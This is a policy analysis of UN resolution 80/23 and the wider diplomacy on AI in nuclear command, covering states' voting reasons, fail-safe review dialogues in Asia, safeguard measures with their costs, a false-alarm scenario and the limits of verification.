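Russia's delegate told the committee that states do not agree on what AI or human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. India made a milder version of this argument on 3 November (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address what is special about human control of nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up work should proceed.

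The resolution's wording is vague. It defines neither "control" nor "oversight", so a government could claim that an officer who merely watches a system is overseeing it. Paragraph 1 also does not clearly rule out software that hides options from a leader, because people can still switch it off. It is unclear whether the Assembly meant the phrase "initiate decisions" in paragraph 2 to cover a program that automatically sets up the emergency call after a warning. Such a program starts the process that leads to a decision but decides nothing itself.

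But under any reasonable definition, a machine that launched missiles when it lost contact with the leader would not be under human control. Russia has also endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in general terms without waiting for a definition. Paragraph 3 is a request for the common understandings that Russia says are missing. Governments could have voted for the resolution and argued about definitions afterwards, as Switzerland was prepared to do.

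The preamble's sixth paragraph, which lists the technical weaknesses of AI, has the most obvious drafting fault. It refers to "automation biases impacting training data", although automation bias affects the people who use a system, not its training data. Switzerland abstained on this paragraph because the wording seemed to confuse the risks of AI with those of any digital system, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. In a separate Assembly vote, the paragraph got 104 votes, 14 fewer than the whole resolution.

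### Benefits the text leaves out

The United States, Britain and France explained their opposition jointly. Their only criticism, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their joint 2022 commitment to human control. The Trump administration had thus restated the broad American rule by October 2025, about six months before repeating it in its report to the NPT review conference.

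Japan and India also wanted more balance, and India added that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. The criticism is fair, because the resolution's one paragraph on opportunities is mainly about using AI to support and verify disarmament and does not mention better warning. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network in which American, Chinese and Russian sources all emphasise improved early warning or threat detection. The Russian sources also mention help with planning retaliation.

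It is less clear why the omission should have decided anyone's vote, because no operative paragraph prohibits AI. Paragraph 1 requires only that people control and oversee systems that "integrate artificial intelligence technology", so a state could install software that recognises false alarms and still comply. More praise for AI in the preamble would not have changed what any government had to do. Australia also criticised the omission but voted in favour.

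Washington probably had a further reason for its vote on nuclear command. It had supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the one in 2025. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote the American delegation as saying that settling AI's future at the UN "would be a gross violation of national sovereignty". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the nuclear command vote consistent with that outlook. But that outlook cannot explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the general resolution.

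RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. This would explain why three governments rejected a text whose central principle they had just reaffirmed. They can interpret and change their own national policies, but a UN resolution gives other states a standard to hold them to. None of the three has given this as its reason.

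India also reaffirmed the principle while declining to support the resolution, almost four months before Foreign Secretary Misri did so in Geneva.

### Whether the nuclear powers should talk first

Russia argued that nuclear-armed states should lead and discuss AI as part of wider talks on strategic stability, because the subject is extremely sensitive. This makes some sense, since only these states know how their warning and command systems work, and outsiders could hardly write detailed rules for them. Australia agreed that nuclear-armed states are responsible for managing nuclear risks, and encouraged Mexico to keep working with them.

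The major nuclear powers were not holding such talks, and the dialogue that three of them promised at Shenzhen a year later had no date. Talks among the five recognised powers would also exclude India, Pakistan and North Korea. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, but Mexico complained in the same debate that it still cannot start negotiating new agreements. The resolution would not stop the nuclear powers from holding their own talks, which could be years away.

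Other countries also have a stake in how nuclear-use decisions are made. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines host American forces that an enemy might attack in a nuclear war, and fallout could reach neutral states. These countries can ask whether a person checks a warning centre's alarms without knowing how the centre works.

The committee's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico had to make its case beforehand. On 30 October it told the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process, and that the consultations had been unusually constructive. It warned that failing to address the problem could lead to a catastrophe.

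These concessions did not win over any nuclear-armed state. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition in the negotiations and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Egypt and Zimbabwe also objected to the word "possible" in the title, because they consider the risks real. Four countries requested separate votes, and eight voted against even paragraph 4, which only schedules another discussion.

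### Pakistan's and China's reservations

According to RSIS's summary, Pakistan's first objection is that the resolution leaves out the nuclear risks of AI outside nuclear command systems. This is the best of the criticisms. Those systems don't include conventional drones that hunt missile launchers, or software that picks an air base near a nuclear headquarters as a target. A broader text might have covered both, but it would have been harder to negotiate. A limit on AI in command systems would still be useful even if drones needed separate rules. Pakistan itself warned the committee that military AI "risks accelerating decision-making beyond human control".

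Its other objection is that states manage their command systems differently and disclose different amounts about them. Secrecy matters more to a country with a small arsenal and a stronger neighbour, because a description of its safeguards could help an enemy find weak points. However, the first request in paragraph 2 is for a statement of policy, which need not reveal how any system works, and reports on implementation are voluntary.

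RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. China may also have disliked the request to publish policies. In the same committee session, China criticised a Japanese disarmament resolution for promoting uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said that each country should act voluntarily, according to its own conditions. China's abstention is still a little awkward, because the preamble quotes the sentence that Xi and Biden agreed in Lima and urges other states to make similar declarations. The United States voted against the resolution, although it had also agreed to that sentence.

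### The subject returns in 2026

UN member states met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for an informal exchange under the general resolution on military AI. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that it was the first such meeting under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the General Assembly.

Paragraph 4 had put the use of AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's autumn agenda. It is unclear whether the First Committee adopted a successor to resolution 80/23 in October or November. The committee did approve Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, by 150 votes to 7 with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press (2026). China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States abstained.

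That resolution noted the failure of the NPT review conference, which had ended in May without consensus. The conference therefore agreed on nothing about AI in nuclear command, and any wording on the subject in its drafts has no standing. The United States restated its policy of human control in its national report. That policy is unilateral, so it does not depend on the conference's outcome.

### Summits on military AI

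A separate series of summits has produced declarations that governments can choose to endorse. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed a "blueprint for action" that included human control over nuclear use (GZERO Media, 2024). The United States and Pakistan endorsed it, but China and India did not. Two months later China accepted the much narrower Lima sentence, so it evidently had not objected to human control as such in Seoul, though it may have objected to the blueprint's wider wording.

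The United States had changed its position by the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the declaration, although China sent a delegation and explained its concept of "human-centered" military AI. The summits can move faster than the UN because they do not need every government's agreement, but they have now lost the support of the United States, the region's strongest military power.

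### Southeast Asia and the ban treaty

In February 2025 the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a joint statement on cooperating on AI in defence. No ASEAN member has nuclear weapons, so the ministers had no nuclear command to regulate. The region's main nuclear agreement is the Bangkok Treaty, which has made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone since 1997. The United States, Britain and France have yet to sign its protocol for nuclear powers. Signing would commit them not to use nuclear weapons against members of the zone, but would not affect how anyone checks a missile warning.

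Indonesia, the Philippines and New Zealand have gone further and joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons completely. Singapore has reservations about the treaty, and Japan voted against a resolution supporting it in 2025. The treaty's 75 parties held their first review conference in New York in late 2026, and on 4 December they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use*.

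The parties' warning about AI covers "early warning systems" as well as command, control and communications. Resolution 80/23 does not mention early warning separately, so a government might argue that its satellites and radars fall outside the resolution's demand. The conference's wording would cover them, but it comes from states that have no such systems.

### A mandate on autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms which cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In November 2026 its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. They did not decide whether it would be binding, but the experts are to make recommendations on that. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement",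 though the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty. A month before the members' decision, 163 states had supported a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs considers this convention the best forum and supports talks on a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". That condition lets Beijing favour a treaty in principle while putting off negotiations. Many states want a two-part approach, which SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes. It would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest.

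Such an instrument could apply to many of the drones that resolution 80/23 does not cover, including those in a war over Taiwan. But the laws of war are mainly meant to protect civilians and spare soldiers needless suffering, and a missile launcher is normally a lawful target. A drone that found and destroyed a DF-26 without harming civilians might comply fully with the new rules, even if the missile was nuclear. To prevent such an attack, the experts would have to add a rule about the danger of nuclear escalation, perhaps one requiring a person to approve any attack on a launcher that might carry a nuclear weapon.

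## Fail-safe reviews and other ways to keep control

A rule on attacking possible nuclear launchers would take years to negotiate, but a government can search its own nuclear forces for weaknesses without other countries' agreement. In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways someone could use one of the country's nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority, and the government then fixes what they find. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-safe device stays safe when it breaks.

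Nuclear commanders want to prevent anyone from using a weapon without a valid order, but they also want every valid order to get through quickly. Most safeguards involve a trade-off between these goals. For example, a coded lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one who has not received the code.

### What is public about the American reviews

The United States has conducted two fail-safe reviews. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the first at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, and a committee under Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick finished it in 1992. The committee heard from experts outside the government and used "red teams", which play the attacker. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) counts more than 50 steps that resulted from the review.

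Most of the steps are still secret. The best documented is the fitting of coded locks to the nuclear missiles on American submarines, which took until 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch. These would give a government a last chance to undo a mistaken launch, but an enemy who learned the signal could use it to destroy missiles in a real war. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon adopted them. The paragraph in the committee's report on reducing nuclear risks with China is entirely blacked out.

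Congress ordered the second review in December 2021, which was to cover nuclear weapons, command networks and the systems that warn of an attack. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. They examined threats from AI, but their findings are not public, and it is not publicly known whether the Trump administration has acted on them.

The Biden administration released none of the findings. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), a summary of a workshop with Pakistani experts, the administration feared that publication would deter other governments from holding reviews because they would expect to have to publish their own findings. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the findings means the only American example that Asian governments can read dates from 1992, long before anyone considered using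 machine learning in a warning centre.

The American work on AI may already be out of date as well. Workshop participants suggested that Washington could update the AI part alone in a smaller "modular" review. They thought other states could start the same way, with one technology or programme, and extend the review to the whole system later.

### Taking the idea to Asia

Sam Nunn, co-founder of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state should hold a fail-safe review. The Initiative, an American organisation, leads the campaign for these reviews. Since 2024 the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts, has organised workshops on the idea with think tanks in China, India and Pakistan.

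On 13 February 2026 the two organisations and three partners published a joint statement signed by 75 senior figures. They include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Amit Sharma, a former commander of India's nuclear forces; and Jehangir Karamat, a former head of Pakistan's army. The two Chinese signatories on the regional list in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Group Statement* (2026) are a professor and the founder of a think tank.

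The signatories warned that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could make nuclear use more likely. They asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards and suggested internal reviews as one way. They also urged the five recognised nuclear powers to endorse the idea jointly at the NPT review conference that spring. There is no public sign that the five did so. Kimball reports that they disagreed at the conference about how, and even whether, to reduce nuclear risks.

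"Fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese, so participants at the first Beijing workshop, in October 2024, compared several alternatives. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) lists them. One meant preventing the loss of control over nuclear weapons, while another meant managing the consequences of an accident after the safeguards have failed. The Chinese and foreign participants agreed that independent reviews were valuable, as long as they involved no foreign inspection.

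A second Beijing workshop followed in October 2025, when the American delegation also met Chinese foreign ministry officials. Participants agreed that a review needs a commitment from the country's leaders, and that no state has to share its results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) records that participants also discussed a joint Chinese–American statement and policies to give leaders more time to decide. It is unclear whether a third workshop, planned for about October 2026, took place.

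Indian participants at a February 2025 dialogue in New Delhi accepted the general value of fail-safe reviews but doubted that India needed them as much as the United States did. They argued that India's no-first-use policy lets it keep its forces on low alert, with warheads separate from missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). This argument is good for weapons in storage but weaker for the missiles in sealed canisters and on submarines that India is now adding. Those missiles would be an obvious subject for a first review.

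At an online workshop in March 2025, Pakistani participants raised the more basic objection that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make fail-safe steps credible. They also asked how a state could prove it had held a review if its results stayed secret, and worried that a rival might exploit any weakness a state disclosed. The Americans replied, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), that each government could decide for itself what to share. That addresses the worry about disclosing weaknesses, but it doesn't explain how a state that kept its results secret could prove it had held a review.

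The next meeting with Pakistan, on 20 and 21 May 2026, was also online, although the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Can South Korea Help Manage Nuclear Risk in the Age of AI?* (2026) calls it the Islamabad workshop. It had moved up to "Track 1.5", with serving officials taking part alongside outside experts. Participants now agreed that voluntary national measures were important in their own right. They noted that only a few people in Pakistan see the risks across the whole nuclear system from day to day, which is an argument for a review that crosses institutional boundaries. Any such review would be entirely secret and involve no outsiders.

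The American participants recommended two principles throughout: reviewers should not run the forces they examine, and people who report weaknesses should not suffer for it. The second principle would be hard to guarantee in China's Rocket Force after the recent purges, because an officer who admitted a fault might be accused of corruption.

No Asian state is publicly known to have begun a review. The workshops have not included North Korea, whose law on automatic retaliation would merit a thorough review.

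### Eight measures and what they cost

A review only produces recommendations, so its value depends on what a government changes afterwards. The measures below would help people keep control when AI is part of the system.

| Measure | What it helps prevent | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people for every critical act | One person's mistake, panic or disobedience | May delay a valid order | Published rules, but not practice |
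| Warning from two independent kinds of sensor | An alarm caused by one faulty sensor | A second network, and time to wait for it | The satellites and radars, but not how software combines their data |
| AI analysis kept off launch networks | A launch started by software | Slower transfer of information | Almost nothing |
| Raw data beside the machine's assessment | Acceptance of a wrong assessment | Training and time to look | Almost nothing |
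| Regular practice without the AI | Loss of the skill to overrule it | Staff time | Perhaps that an exercise took place |
| A posture that needs no answer within minutes | A launch on an unconfirmed warning | Possible loss of missiles in silos | Some signs of readiness, but not secret orders |
| A hotline for AI incidents | Mistaking a malfunction for an attack | Little money, but a rival may lie | Both sides can test the line |
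| A ban on attacks against nuclear command | Fear of losing the ability to retaliate | Fewer military options | Missile strikes, but cyberattacks only with difficulty |

The case for involving a second person is old. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships (RSIS, *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?*, 2025). But a second person helps only if the act cannot go ahead without their consent. Several Indian officers were present at the accidental BrahMos launch in 2022, but their presence did not prevent it. In the United States, the requirement for a second person's consent does not apply to the president, who decides alone.

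AI can weaken a two-person rule if both people rely on the same screen. Suppose each officer accepts one false alarm in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred. But suppose that in 8 per cent of false alarms the software's assessment is so convincing that anyone would believe it. The chance that both are fooled is then

s + (1 − s)q²

where s is the share of alarms that fool everyone and q is each officer's chance of accepting one of the others. For each officer to accept 10 per cent overall, q has to be about 2 per cent. Both officers are then fooled by slightly more than 8 per cent of false alarms, so the second one has made hardly any difference. Giving them different evidence would do more good than adding a third officer at the same screen.

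Showing raw data is one way to provide that evidence. It works best if officers write down their own interpretation before they see the machine's, because a high confidence score can influence how they read an ambiguous image. RSIS warns that a person responsible for a launch may also feel less pressure if an AI has supported the decision. An officer who has already recorded a different opinion would find it harder to shift responsibility to the software.

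Officers also need practice at reading the data without help. A warning centre could replay old recordings on a training screen, mixing real alarms with false ones, while another crew keeps watch. The retired general John Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient. He argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

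AI can be kept off launch networks by a physical gap or by automated "firebreaks", which Kimball also recommends. A physical gap leaves no connection, so a person has to carry the AI's output across. Firebreaks would block any step towards nuclear use until a human approved it. They are more convenient, but they are software, which can contain errors or let in an attacker. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley to draw up a detailed list of such options.

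Critics of restrictions on AI argue that keeping it out of nuclear decisions also has drawbacks. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that an American president under attack would probably have few prepared options, and that AI tools could help. A gap between analysis and launch would still allow such tools, as long as people reviewed their suggestions.

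A slower nuclear posture is riskier for some states than for others. North Korean and Pakistani leaders have far fewer weapons than an American president, and less confidence that their forces would survive a first strike. Spending, for example on better-protected launchers and communications, could reduce the difference, but it would also make a small state's nuclear force harder to destroy, which its rivals would dislike.

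### One false warning, two command systems

Suppose two countries receive the same false satellite warning of twelve incoming missiles, caused by sunlight on clouds. Real missiles would land 30 minutes after launch. As in the illustrative American timings, each country would have to order retaliation by minute 21 for its own missiles to leave their silos in time. The first country has none of the eight measures, and the second has all of them.

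| Minute | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The satellite reports twelve missiles | The satellite reports twelve missiles |
| 8 | A program merges the satellite data with stray radar echoes and gives a 97 per cent chance of attack. One officer passes this on | Two officers look at the infrared images and see that the bright spots do not move like missiles. They report a doubtful alarm |
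| 12 | The leader hears a summary written by software and has nine minutes to decide | A separate radar crew, which has not seen the satellite data, reports an empty sky. The leader hears both reports |
| 16 | Software has sent launchers out of their garrisons. The rival sees them and raises its own alert, so the program increases its estimate to 99 per cent | An officer calls the rival, which says it has launched nothing |
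| 21 | The leader must fire or risk losing the silos | The leader waits, because submarines and mobile launchers would survive an attack |
| 30 | Nothing lands, but a counterstrike may be on its way | Nothing lands |

The first country makes its worst mistake at minute 16, when its program treats the rival's alert as new evidence of an attack. The rival was only reacting to the launchers that the program had moved. A person might make the same mistake, but would at least have a chance to connect the alert to the launchers.

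In the second country, the officers and the radar crew make a false alarm less likely to convince the leader. The slower posture protects the country even if they all mistake the false alarm for a real attack, because a leader who believes the warning can still wait for the first explosion. This posture is also the only one of the eight measures that would work against an unforeseen failure.

If the attack had been real, the second country would have lost its silos and perhaps its capital, and its leader would have needed a reliable way to pass on command. A missile fired from a submarine 15 minutes away would have left less time for the radar check. An error inside the warning computers, like the stray exercise data of 1979, could have made both sensors useless unless somebody checked them directly.

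### What a rival can verify

Traditional arms control works because missiles and launchers are large and hard to hide. Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their long-range launchers at present numbers. He puts these at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China, including empty silos. Satellites could check most of this freeze, just as they revealed China's new silo fields.

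Software has no visible size, and a government can copy or change it overnight. An inspector who read every line of a warning program would not know what was running the next day. The government could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the program does. But a rival would still have to trust that the approved program was the one in use, and that no other computer was running a different one. Even an honest inspection might not reveal how a trained model would respond to an unfamiliar signal.

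The inspected state would also give away the information an attacker needs most. To show that a launch network has no connection to an AI system, it would have to reveal where the network runs and what it does connect to. Governments withhold this information even from their own citizens. In June 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, which examined whether the United States could still command its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack. The evaluation's public page has no redacted version.

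So outsiders have to rely largely on assurances. In May 2026 Russia told the NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and that new technology would not change this. Nobody outside Russia can test that statement, because satellite images cannot show what role human judgement plays.

A government could offer partial evidence of a review by publishing its mandate, the names of its members and the date they finished, while keeping the findings secret. This would partly answer the Pakistani question about proof, though a determined government could stage a sham review. Kimball suggests that states report regularly on their AI tools and safeguards to a standing group of government experts, which would go further than the voluntary reports requested in resolution 80/23. He also wants independent audits. In a country whose parliament has real powers, auditors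 with security clearances could verify a great deal on its behalf, but a rival state would have little reason to believe them.

Another proposal is to judge the whole system by a number. Alice Saltini and a co-author, writing in War on the Rocks, want states to agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators of civil nuclear power do for accidents. The yearly probability would be roughly

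false alarms per year × share that reach the leader × share on which the leader launches

If there were one false alarm in ten years, one in a hundred reached the leader, and the leader fired on one in a hundred of those, an accidental launch would occur about once in 100,000 years. If a short deadline made the leader fire on one in five, it would occur about once in 5,000 years. The advantage of this approach is that a government could not meet the limit just by putting a person in the loop. But nobody can measure how likely the leader is to fire. A regulator can inspect a power station, but between rivals the limit would be one more assurance that nobody could check. A government could still use the calculation privately to find the weakest point in its safeguards.

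### Which measures need a partner

The first five measures in the table work even if only one state adopts them. Two officers will catch more errors than one, whatever the rival's warning centre does, and a government has its own reasons to want accurate warnings. Verification therefore matters less than it does for limits on weapons, where a state that keeps its promise can end up at a disadvantage to one that cheats.

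A state with well-hidden nuclear forces can adopt a slower posture immediately, without its rival's cooperation, but its leaders may abandon it if they believe the rival's drones and satellites can find those forces. The rival could help by limiting its search for them or by agreeing not to attack nuclear command systems. Both sides would have to act for the slower posture to last through a war.

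Hotlines and bans on attack work only if another state takes part. Jiang and Sisson have proposed both for the United States and China, and American experts at the March 2025 workshop hoped that reviews in several countries would lead to an agreement not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear systems. A state that found its own systems vulnerable to such attacks could guess that its rival's were too. But the discovery might also tempt it to attack, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give up access they already had. In the Korea Times, the Pakistani scholar Salma Malik suggests that South Korea could lead work on regional crisis-management mechanisms. This would at least involve a country that has a nuclear-armed neighbour but no nuclear weapons of its own.

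Measures that work without another state's cooperation protect a state only from its own mistakes. India could adopt all of them and still lose a city because of a false alarm in Pakistan, so each country has an interest in the quality of the other's safeguards. The Kirkpatrick committee recommended that the United States consider sharing some safety and control technology with other countries, case by case. A simple mechanical lock would be fairly easy to share, because the recipient could take it apart and see how it worked. Few governments would accept a rival's warning software, because they could never be sure what else it had been built to do.
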